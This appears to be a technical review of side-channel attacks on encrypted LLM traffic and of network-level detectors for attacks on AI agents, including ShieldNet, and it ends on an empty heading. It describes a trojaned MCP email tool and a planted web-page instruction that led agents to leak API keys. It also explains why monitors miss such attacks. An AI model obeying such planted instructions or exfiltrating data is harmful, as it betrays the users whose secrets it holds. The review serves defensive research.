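*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) considers an eavesdropper who wants to identify which chats are about a chosen sensitive topic, a less ambitious goal than reconstructing their text. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and can record encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or alter it.

The target topic was the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used a language model to write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version to each model 100 times. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They shuffled all the questions together and inserted extra spaces at random, so that the provider could not answer repeated questions faster from a cache. For each reply, they recorded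 only the sizes of the TLS records and the time between them.

They did this with 28 models from major providers, all of which newer models have since replaced. For each model, they trained three kinds of classifier to separate target chats from background chats:

- LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.
- An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences. This one read each sequence of sizes and times both forwards and backwards.
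- BERT is a language model that had already learned from ordinary text. The researchers sorted the sizes and times into 50 bins each and gave every bin its own "word", so that BERT could read a reply's traffic as if it were a sentence.

The classifiers were trained on 80 versions of the money laundering question and tested on the other 20, so they could not succeed just by memorising the replies to particular wordings. However, the background questions covered topics as varied as rainbows and coding bootcamps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from a closer topic, such as tax fraud.

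The researchers scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises its precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Guessing would score a little under 50%, because almost half the recorded chats were about the target topic. The table gives the best result from the three classifiers for seven of the models. The last two columns show the estimated precision if only one chat in about 10,000 were about money laundering.

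| Model and host | Tokens per message | AUPRC, sizes only | AUPRC, times only | AUPRC, both | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
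| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. Classifiers usually did almost as well with record sizes alone as with sizes and timing together. For Claude 3 Haiku, though, sizes and timing each gave about 80% alone and 91.2% together. GPT-4o mini leaked more through OpenAI's service than through Microsoft's, so the leak depends on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself.

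### One target among 10,000 chats

Very few of the chats seen by an eavesdropper who watches everyone's traffic will concern the target topic. With 10,000 background chats for each target chat, even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce ten false alarms for every target chat, whether or not the classifier detects it. Classifiers with AUPRC above 90% in a balanced test could therefore still have a precision near 1%.

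McDonald and Bar Or projected 100% precision for 17 models at recalls up to 20%, and for eight of these at 50% recall as well. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify users who ask about money laundering or political dissent. It also warns that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

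That limitation is serious because, at 50% recall, a single false alarm could lower the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. The 10.5% figure, which recurs in the projections, is what one false alarm among about 2,340 background chats would produce, and that is a fifth of the number collected. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on all 11,716 background questions, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An eavesdropper would then get two or three false alarms per 10,000 chats, and precision at 20% recall would be about 7%. The experiment is strong evidence that the topic leaks, but much weaker evidence that mass surveillance would work without false alarms.

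McDonald and Bar Or describe their results as a lower bound, because a real eavesdropper could collect more data and follow the same user over many chats. In a test using about 121,000 recorded chats with one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, all three classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. But the researchers recorded all their traffic on cloud machines and acknowledge that more varied traffic and network noise could reduce performance. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Akbari and colleagues' classifiers lost most of their accuracy on a different network.

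### Padding, batching and injected packets

Providers can hide the sizes of tokens by padding each message with random text. After the 2024 study, Cloudflare added a field called "p", containing a random number of characters, to every streamed message. The packet for "Port" might then be 100 bytes long in one reply and 120 in the next. Applications ignore the extra field, so Cloudflare's customers did not have to change their software.

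McDonald and Bar Or notified providers of Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the padding is on by default and adds a small overhead, which developers can avoid by turning it off if they trust the network.

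Padding reduced the attack's AUPRC on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. The earlier results suggest that a drop of a few percentage points can turn a usable surveillance tool into one that mostly raises false alarms. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% on the same model without padding, and its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. Microsoft considers the remaining leak too small to be a practical risk, though McDonald and Bar Or caution that better attacks could change this.

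Batching, or sending several tokens in one message, hides the length of each token and leaves fewer time gaps to measure. In simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service was an unexplained exception, where the attack's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's service already sent about four tokens at a time and was still among the most exposed. Batching also makes text appear in larger, less frequent chunks, and in the extreme case the whole answer arrives at once.

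A provider can also inject fake packets at random moments. This doesn't delay the real tokens, but it typically doubles or triples traffic. Injecting packets reduced the attack's score on GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%.

Stronger protection requires sending more data. Wei and colleagues reduced their attack's accuracy to the level of random guessing by padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, which made the text 230 times longer. The real increase would be smaller, because that figure excludes the formatting around the text. With the overhead in Cloudflare's example, a 95-byte packet would grow to 1,115 bytes, about 12 times its original size. Adding up to 48 random bytes made the text only five to eight times longer and brought the attack's accuracy close to random guessing for two of the three speculative decoding methods tested. For the third, which looks up its guesses in a store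 of earlier conversations, the attack still identified 27% of the questions.

Hiding packet sizes does not hide their timing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reviews defences developed for web browsing and explains that attackers broke several by using whatever information the defence left exposed. Sending data at a constant rate can in theory remove the differences in traffic, but one such scheme more than doubled the bandwidth used. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that an effective defence must change the whole traffic profile.

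Even good padding may not reach the user. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying chat applications and found a full set of defences in only one, the large providers' own chat websites. Many other applications run on a company's server, which gets answers from a model provider and passes them to the user's browser. The provider may pad or batch its traffic, but the company's server removes the padding and often sends the answer on one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the user can then see the same detail as if the provider had no defences.

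Zhang and colleagues built a system that combines packet sizes and timing with a language model's predictions about the text. In tests on medical and legal applications, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompt. The conditions were favourable because the prompts came from structured datasets and the system could use thousands of similar conversations that the researchers had already recorded. It would probably recover less from an ordinary chat on an unpredictable subject.

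### The cost to defenders

No detector can reveal a passive eavesdropper at work. The provider might notice the attacker sending thousands of similar questions earlier to collect training data. But the attacker can do that from any ordinary account, long before the surveillance begins, and the provider could not learn from it whose traffic the attacker planned to watch. Microsoft advises users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose services that don't stream their answers.

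A defender on the network path depends on the same information as the eavesdropper. If a classifier can recognise questions about money laundering, a company might train a similar one to recognise attempts to misuse a model. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, a system that identifies which agent produced a stream of encrypted traffic, with an F1-score of 0.866. They point out that this approach needs separate training for each agent and provider and gives only a probability. They also object that a company tool that infers topics comes uncomfortably close to reading content it should not read.

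Padding that protects users from an eavesdropper also hides the same information from a network detector. Random padding hides the length of each token but not the number of messages or the duration of the reply, so a detector could still notice the long delays that injected decoy puzzles cause. Batching hides some of the timing, injected packets make the message count unreliable, and a constant sending rate would leave very little to analyse. None of these measures affects a detector at the provider or at a decrypting proxy, which can read the text.

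A company could turn off the padding in OpenAI's API to help its own network detector, but anyone else on the path between the company and OpenAI could then also see the size information that the padding had hidden.

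## Recognising adversarial prompts from packet patterns, and the problem of rare attacks

If packet sizes and timing can reveal the topic of a chat, they may also reveal that someone is trying to misuse the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) mainly examines what an eavesdropper could learn, but one of its six prompt categories consists of adversarial requests. Its results therefore give a rough idea of how well a defender on the network path could recognise such requests without reading them.

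The researchers used 60 prompts, ten each for summarisation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent each prompt to each of ten open models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, in 100 separate sessions, which produced 60,000 chats. The observer knew only the time, size and direction of each packet, and could tell where one chat ended and the next began.

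The researchers reduced each chat to 168 statistics and trained random forests on them, first to identify which model had answered and then to identify the kind of prompt. They put all sessions with the same prompt in either the training data or the test data, so no test prompt had appeared in training.

### Identifying the model from bursts

The classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 95.7% in a more detailed comparison that used only one session for each pairing of model and prompt.

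Most of the signal was in the bursts, which are unbroken runs of data-carrying packets travelling in one direction. If the client sends one packet, the server sends five and the client sends one more, the exchange has three bursts. The researchers measured how many bursts each chat had, how large they were, how long they lasted and how far apart they were. These 75 statistics alone gave an accuracy of 94.2%. Removing them lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 86.3%, while removing any other group of statistics, such as packet sizes or timing, did not lower it.

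Bursts are informative because they combine the amount of data in each run of packets with its duration and spacing. The server sent each piece of text as the model produced it, so the model's tokens, formatting and speed all affected the pattern. The total size of an answer loses this detail and varies with the question. Total size alone identified the model only 23.1% of the time.

The size of the server's smallest burst was nearly enough to identify the model, because it barely varied within each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the serving software may be responsible, for example through the messages that end a stream. They conclude that the classifier recognises a whole deployed system and not just a model's architecture. This makes the 97.7% figure less dependable, because a provider could change such a value by updating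 its software without changing the model.

The fingerprint also depends on how users word their prompts. When the researchers added extra instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.

### Recognising the adversarial category

A defender looking for attacks needs to know what kind of prompt the user sent. The length of the encrypted request is an easy clue, and it identified the category 51.7% of the time. Summarisation requests were by far the longest, with a median of 1,388 bytes. But anyone can lengthen or shorten a prompt without changing its purpose, so the study focused on a harder test that used only the model's response.

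In that test, the classifiers identified the category with an average accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7% for prompt categories, which is higher than the averages in its detailed results. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, so a defender would first need to know which model had answered. Timing statistics alone gave 55.4% accuracy, the highest of any single group. Packet sizes added the most information not found in the other groups, and removing them lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. The classifiers most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, since both tend to produce answers with several steps and similar timing.

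The published results label the categories only as C1 to C6. C6 is presumably the adversarial category, because the text identifies C2 as code and C3 as mathematics, matching the order in which the researchers introduce the categories. Recall for C6 was 71.2% and precision was 66.4%. If the adversarial category is C5 instead, recall was 59.6% and precision was 66.1%.

It is unclear what the classifiers recognised in the adversarial chats, and the results don't separate failed attacks from successful ones. The classifiers' only input was the response, and a model that refuses a request may give a short, formulaic answer. A classifier that had learned to recognise refusals would detect failed attacks and miss the successful ones, which matter more.

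The test also contained only ten adversarial prompts. Repeating each one 100 times with ten models shows how much the answers vary, but does not make the attacks more varied. Large commercial services may behave differently from the small models in the test, especially if they pad or batch their answers. Every chat in the test belonged to one of the six categories. On a real network, the classifier would also have to handle translations, poems and tax questions, but could only assign each to one of those six.

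### Agents and their tasks

The benchmark also includes teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analysing contracts. The number of runs is 2,838 in the abstract but 3,970 in the description of the data. According to the abstract, a classifier could identify the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, but accuracy in the detailed tests was about 85% to 86%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. When the observer had traffic from only one agent, accuracy was still 66.5% or 78.0%, depending on how the team was organised.

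The researchers organised the teams in two ways, which they call topologies. In a star, a central planner assigns work and collects results. In a graph, every agent communicates directly with every other. A classifier identified 83% of tasks when trained and tested on the same topology, but 52% when trained on one and tested on the other. A company might reorganise its agents for reasons unrelated to security, and its detector would then need new training data. Conditions were otherwise favourable to the classifier, because all the agents used the same small model and the researchers recorded the traffic inside one machine, with no real network to disturb the timing.

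Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied traffic between users and individual agents. Their system, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and feeds the counts to a neural network. It distinguished five agent behaviours with 94.1% accuracy. One was generating an image, which produces some text, a pause and then a large burst. When AgentPrint had to identify which of 50 agents a person was using, its median F1-score stayed above 0.80 even if the traffic included agents absent from its training data.

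An observer can infer a person's occupation from the mix of agents they use over time. AgentPrint's top three predictions, out of 12 occupational groups, included the right one for 73.9% of simulated users. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred to use. A company that identified agents this way for security would also be collecting personal information about its staff.

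Neither experiment tested whether hijacking an agent changes its traffic. An attacker may leave the agent's usual pattern of work largely intact and change only the recipient of an email or payment. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing) for detecting attacks from tool-call metadata. The detector it proposes needs to read the tools' inputs and outputs.

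### One attack in a thousand requests

In the benchmark, one chat in six was adversarial, far more than most services would expect. To estimate how the classifier would perform when attacks are rarer, we need its false positive rate, which we can calculate from the published precision and recall.

Suppose the test contains 1,000 chats from each category. With 71.2% recall, the classifier flags about 712 of the adversarial ones. These make up 66.4% of everything it flags, so it flags about 1,072 chats. The other 360 are false alarms from the 5,000 chats in the other five categories, so the false positive rate is about 7.2%.

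Now let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Among N requests, Nb are attacks, and the detector flags NbR of them. The other N(1 − b) requests are benign, and it wrongly flags N(1 − b)F of those. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the total, and N cancels out:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign requests. The detector catches about 712 attacks and raises about 72,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 1%. The figures for C5 give almost the same precision.

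To find the false positive rate that would give a desired precision P, we can rearrange the formula:

F = R × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P

For 50% precision the last factor is 1, so with one attack per 1,000 requests, F would have to be 0.071%, or about one false alarm for every 1,400 benign requests. The benchmark's classifier raises about 100 times as many false alarms. The table shows how the results depend on the base rate, assuming recall stays at 71.2%.

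| Attacks among requests | Attacks caught per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 6, as in the benchmark | 118,600 | 60,100 | 66.4% | 14.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,100 | 71,400 | 9.1% | 0.72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 712 | 72,000 | 1.0% | 0.071% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 72,100 | 0.1% | 0.0071% |

Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, perfect recall with the same false positive rate would give a precision of only 1.4%.

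Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers logged 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one benign event in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce its precision only to 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one benign event in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and its precision would be about 2%.

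Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is usually limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of people who monitor power stations and factories suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

Detectors that read the text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers that look for prompt injections. One had an F1-score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim designed that set to provoke false alarms, so the result doesn't show the rate in everyday use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations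 of detectors that work from records of agents' tool calls. Malicious or anomalous examples made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal ones. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues built had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

Precision also depends on what the benign traffic contains. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary benign sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions that resembled attacks. Similarly, the packet benchmark's classifier mislabelled 12.1% of C5 chats and 9.1% of C4 chats as C6, compared with an average of about 5% of chats in the other categories. If C6 is the adversarial category, then C5 is technical explanation, and a software company whose staff often ask for technical explanations could get many more false alarms than the 7.2% average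 implies.

### Stricter thresholds

The benchmark's classifier chose the most likely of six labels. An operator could instead raise an alarm only when the score for the adversarial category is very high, but the benchmark doesn't report what share of attacks the classifier would still catch. That share could be small, since the 2016 Cisco malware detector's recall fell to 1.3% at a strict threshold when it had to work without handshake data.

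Detectors that read the text can do much better. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt injection detector trained specifically for low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of the attacks in its test, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier detector. With one attack per 1,000 requests, its precision would be about 40%, compared with about 9% for the earlier one.

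An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only traffic where attacks are more likely. Jacob and colleagues point out that people chatting directly with a model have little reason to inject instructions against themselves. A company that checks only its own application's requests therefore has an easier task than a provider that checks every chat. Excluding direct chats helps with prompt injection but not with jailbreaks, which often come from the person chatting.

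Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one benign request in 1,400, an operator would need about 4,200 independent benign examples with no false alarms. The packet benchmark has only 50 different benign prompts, and repeated sessions with the same prompt are not independent.

Researchers also often choose the threshold using the same benign examples they use to report results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this when comparing prompt-injection detectors, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a real operator has to choose the threshold in advance. The right threshold can also change after deployment. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in their test data to simulate unfamiliar tools, one detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% at the same threshold.

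### Accounts and second opinions

An operator can also score an account over many requests instead of judging each request separately. At a 7.2% false positive rate, 20 benign requests would trigger one or two alarms on average, while 20 adversarial ones would trigger about 14. Scoring accounts helps less if the same harmless user keeps triggering the detector, as a programmer who often asks technical questions might. An attacker who needs only one successful prompt may also never build up a suspicious record.

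A weak detector can be useful as a first filter for a more accurate one. In the example with a million requests, the packet classifier flags about 73,000, and attacks are roughly ten times as common among those as among all requests. Suppose a second detector with PromptShield's 65.3% recall and 0.1% false positive rate then checks the flagged requests. If the two detectors make unrelated errors, the pair would catch about 465 attacks and raise about 72 false alarms, for a precision of about 87%. The second detector alone would catch 653 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The filter improves precision and leaves the second detector fewer requests to check, but the pair misses some attacks that the second detector would catch alone.

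Model providers already filter requests in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens every exchange for jailbreaks with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because they led to another check instead of a refusal, so Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A later version, which used the model's internal activity for the first check, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic after all checks.

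Google DeepMind uses a similar approach for requests related to cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

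The first stage in these systems has access to the text or to the model's internal activity. A packet filter would save the provider some computation, but it would work from poorer information. A company watching its own network has more to gain, because it could in principle read only the suspicious chats and leave the rest private. But the benchmark's classifier needs the response, so it can flag a chat only after most or all of the exchange is over. By then the company can no longer insert a decrypting proxy into that connection, and forward secrecy prevents it from decrypting a recording with the server's long-term key. To read a flagged chat, the company would need to have saved the session keys or the text in advance. It would have to do this for every chat, so it would be able to read even those the filter never flags.

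## ShieldNet: catching trojaned agent tools by decrypting their traffic

A company can read a suspicious connection only if it arranged for decryption before the connection began. Staff may object to having their own chats decrypted, but decryption is easier to justify for agents, whose tools can read files and contact other machines without anyone watching. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ShieldNet, a detector that decrypts an agent's traffic on the machine where the agent runs and looks for tools that secretly attack the network or send out data.

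### Trojaned tools and planted instructions

Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that anyone can publish. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that one of them, postmark-mcp, was stealing email. Its developer had copied the code of a legitimate email tool and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. Emails still reached their recipients, so users and their agents had no reason to notice. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported 1,643 downloads in total.

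Yuan and colleagues call this kind of program an MCP tool trojan. Its name, description and output match those of a legitimate tool, and only its code is malicious. For example, an agent that uses a trojaned clock tool to look up the time in Kolkata gets the right time, but the tool also copies the settings of a device on the company's network.

A trojan can work without fooling the language model, unlike the related attack of tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes instructions into a tool's description and relies on the model to follow them. Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests this by putting them in parts of a page that users rarely see, such as its description tag. One such instruction told the agent to "verify connectivity" by sending the user's API key to an outside address. When the user asked for a summary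 of the page, the agent leaked secrets in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer was a normal summary. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the agent used a small, seven-billion-parameter model and had the secrets directly in its context.

A defender can look for planted instructions in the text the model reads and the tool calls it makes, but with a trojaned tool, the agent's log contains only a sensible request and a correct answer. In both cases, stolen data still has to leave over the network. Lan and colleagues had the most success by restricting which domains the agent could contact, which worked considerably better than adding defences to the prompt.

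### How ShieldNet works

ShieldNet runs a decrypting proxy on the agent's machine, through which the agent and its local tools reach outside services. It also blocks QUIC so programs fall back to TLS over TCP, which the proxy can decrypt.

Many attacks don't use web requests, so ShieldNet also records raw packets. It turns the packets into short events, each giving the time, the protocol and the machines involved, and merges these with the decrypted requests into one log. Most logs are a few thousand tokens long, short enough for a small language model to read whole.

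In the study's trojaned clock example, the log begins with the agent's request to a model, which contains the user's question and the names of two available tools. The model replies that the agent should call the clock. The log then shows dozens of exchanges between two machines on the internal network over SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. The agent then sends the clock's answer to the model, which tells the user that it is 12:29 PM. Although the clock runs locally, the proxy can read its answer when the agent passes it to the model.

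ShieldNet classifies these logs with Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The prompt contains the names of known attacks and an instruction to answer with one of them or "benign". ShieldNet treats any other answer as benign. The researchers compressed the model's original weights to four bits each and froze them, then trained a small set of added weights on about 6,000 labelled examples.

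The trained model takes about one second per log on a single workstation graphics card, so the decrypted text can stay on the machine. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds and an average of 14,200 tokens, and a company that used it would also send its decrypted traffic to another firm.

In live use, ShieldNet classifies a tool's events while the tool is still running. It uses a sliding window of the latest 100 events, which moves forward 50 events at a time, and flags the tool as soon as any window looks malicious.

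### A benchmark made mostly of attacks

There are too few known trojans to train or test a detector, so Yuan and colleagues made their own. They started with 139 real MCP servers and chose 29 attacks based on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, that leave traces on a network. Some search the network for other machines, while others send out data in small pieces or hide it in DNS lookups.

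A coding agent inserted attack scripts into the tools without changing how they appeared to users. A second agent then used the tools to answer ordinary requests while the researchers recorded the traffic. The researchers kept a malicious example only if the second agent had called the intended tool and the recording showed that the attack had run.

The resulting benchmark contains 1,226 tools. Almost all appear once in clean form and about 20 times with different attacks added. The researchers trained ShieldNet on tools from 30 servers and tested it on tools from the other 109. Their main comparison used 992 clean examples and 18,945 trojaned ones, so about 95% were malicious.

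This imbalance makes F1 scores misleading. A detector that flagged every example would have 100% recall and 95% precision, for an F1 score of 0.974. Safe-NID, a neural network detector in the comparison, did flag every example. The problem shows up in the false positive rate, which would be 100%, and in balanced accuracy, which would be 0.5.

The researchers' method of confirming each attack could also have caused data leakage. According to the April 2026 version of the study, every attack script performed a small extra action, such as a ping, to show that it had run. A detector might find attacks by spotting this marker, without learning anything about the attacks themselves. The published log of the trojaned clock does contain a ping, sent between the same two machines as the SNMP traffic. However, in a separate test of live detection, the researchers removed the packets that marked the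 end of each attack, and ShieldNet still caught 99.4% of attacks, so it probably did not depend on the marker.

### Comparing ShieldNet with other detectors

Scanners that check MCP servers before use detected few of the trojans. Three had F1-scores between 0.03 and 0.17 in the April version. The highest-scoring, Ramparts, wrongly flagged 12.4% of clean tools, and its F1-score implies that it flagged only about a tenth of the trojaned ones. This is expected if a scanner relies on descriptions, which are the same for clean and trojaned tools.

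GPT-5.2 did no better when it read the tools' inputs and outputs. It flagged about 0.5% of the malicious runs and 0.5% of the harmless ones, so the text didn't help it identify the trojaned tools.

Detectors that used the network traffic had more information. In the table, a run is one recorded use of a tool. The researchers flagged a tool if any of its runs looked malicious, so the rates per tool are higher.

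| Detector | False positives per tool | False positives per run | F1 per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suricata, a rule-based system | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 94.2% | 84.7% | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.4% | 17.3% | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 12.6% | 0.757 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.4% | 13.3% | 0.855 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 12.7% | 0.853 |
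| ShieldNet | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.995 |

ShieldNet's F1-score per tool was 0.998. Claude Opus 5, a far larger model, raised about 12 times as many false alarms per tool. Its F1-score implies that it also missed about a quarter of the malicious runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models. Most of their false alarms came from one mistake about ARP, the protocol that machines on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. Each of these models labelled 23% to 28% of the clean tools as scanning the network through ARP, because it mistook routine requests between the researchers' containers for a scan. Unlike these models, ShieldNet was trained on examples of such requests. A sentence in the prompt explaining that the requests were normal might have removed many of the general-purpose models' errors.

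By the same reasoning, ShieldNet could do worse on a company's network, where normal traffic differs from that of the test containers. Akbari and colleagues' classifiers had this problem, although ShieldNet can read much more than those classifiers could.

General-purpose models did well on attacks with a distinctive pattern, such as bursts of lookups for random-looking domain names. But they scored near zero at identifying encrypted data theft and transfers split into small chunks, which both resemble an agent's own calls to online services. ShieldNet identified nearly all attacks of both kinds.

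ShieldNet wrongly flagged 22 clean tools, labelling 15 of them as ARP scans. Most of the 22 exchange data with outside services, such as advertising platforms, social media and market data feeds. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving each server a list of services it may contact.

The researchers also withheld three kinds of attack from training to test whether ShieldNet could recognise new ones. Its F1-scores on these were between 0.949 and 0.982. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it has learned what benign traffic looks like and flags anything that doesn't match. But their own analysis shows that it may simply have matched the withheld attacks to similar ones in its training data. ShieldNet labelled two of them, "Standard Encoding" and "Web Protocols", as "Non-Standard Encoding", which it was trained on. It labelled the third, "Traffic Signaling", as "Port Knocking", which MITRE lists as a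 subtype of Traffic Signaling. An attack with no close equivalent in the training data would be a harder test.

At a false positive rate of 0.8%, ShieldNet would raise about four false alarms a day for an agent that uses tools 500 times daily. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 11% of ShieldNet's alarms would be real, compared with 0.6% for Claude Opus 5. Analysts may have less work than this suggests, because false alarms tend to come from particular tools. A company with 50 tools might expect ShieldNet to wrongly flag one, which an analyst could examine once and then approve.

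### What happens without decryption

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test without the decrypted text to find out how much ShieldNet depends on it. They also removed the event log, so that the classifier had to read raw packets. The recall figures below are calculated from the published false positive rates and balanced accuracies.

| Version | False positive rate | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
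|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full ShieldNet | 2.3% | 99.7% | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Without decryption | 89.7% | 99.9% | 0.551 | 0.977 |
| Without decryption or event log | 38.5% | 72.3% | 0.669 | 0.829 |

Without decryption, ShieldNet still caught almost every trojan, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 890 of the 992 clean tools. Its balanced accuracy was 0.551, barely better than guessing, but its F1-score hardly changed.

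ShieldNet failed because an agent's normal work looks like data theft from outside. To answer a question, the agent uploads text, which may include the contents of private files, to a model provider over an encrypted connection. Its tools then open more encrypted connections to other services. A trojan that steals a document does much the same, and without decryption all of this traffic looks like encrypted uploads. A detector that can read the traffic can recognise one upload as the user's question and another as a search query, then concentrate on whatever the task doesn't explain.

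Decryption is therefore useful mainly for ruling out harmless connections. In the clock example, the SNMP traffic was part of the packet recording and did not have to pass through the proxy. The decrypted text added the user's question, which made it clear that the task gave the clock no reason to contact network equipment. (GPT-4.1 had the same log and called it benign, reasoning that the user had asked for the time and received it.)

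The training data may explain why the errors were mostly false alarms. About 96% of the training examples were malicious, so a classifier that can't tell whether a connection is malicious will usually be right if it guesses that it is. With more clean examples, losing the decrypted text might have caused more missed attacks and fewer false alarms.

Removing the event log as well produced fewer false alarms but many more missed attacks. Raw packet recordings were often too long for the classifier, which could read only about 32,000 tokens, so the researchers cut them short. The cuts removed evidence of attacks along with harmless traffic, so it is hard to tell how much the event log contributes.

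The experiment doesn't show that every detector needs decryption. A model designed for packet sizes and timing, and trained on encrypted traffic from the start, might beat 0.551. A company could also rule out many harmless connections by their host names, if ECH doesn't hide them. That would work against a trojan that sends data to an unfamiliar server.

The postmark-mcp tool stole emails through the same email service it was supposed to use, so the destination of its traffic would not have revealed the theft. Without decryption, the only clue would have been a slightly longer request. Decryption makes the extra recipient readable, but a detector still has to work out that the user never asked for one. None of the 29 attacks in the benchmark closely resembles this theft, so ShieldNet's results give little evidence of whether it would catch the best-known real example.

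### Detecting attacks in tool-call records

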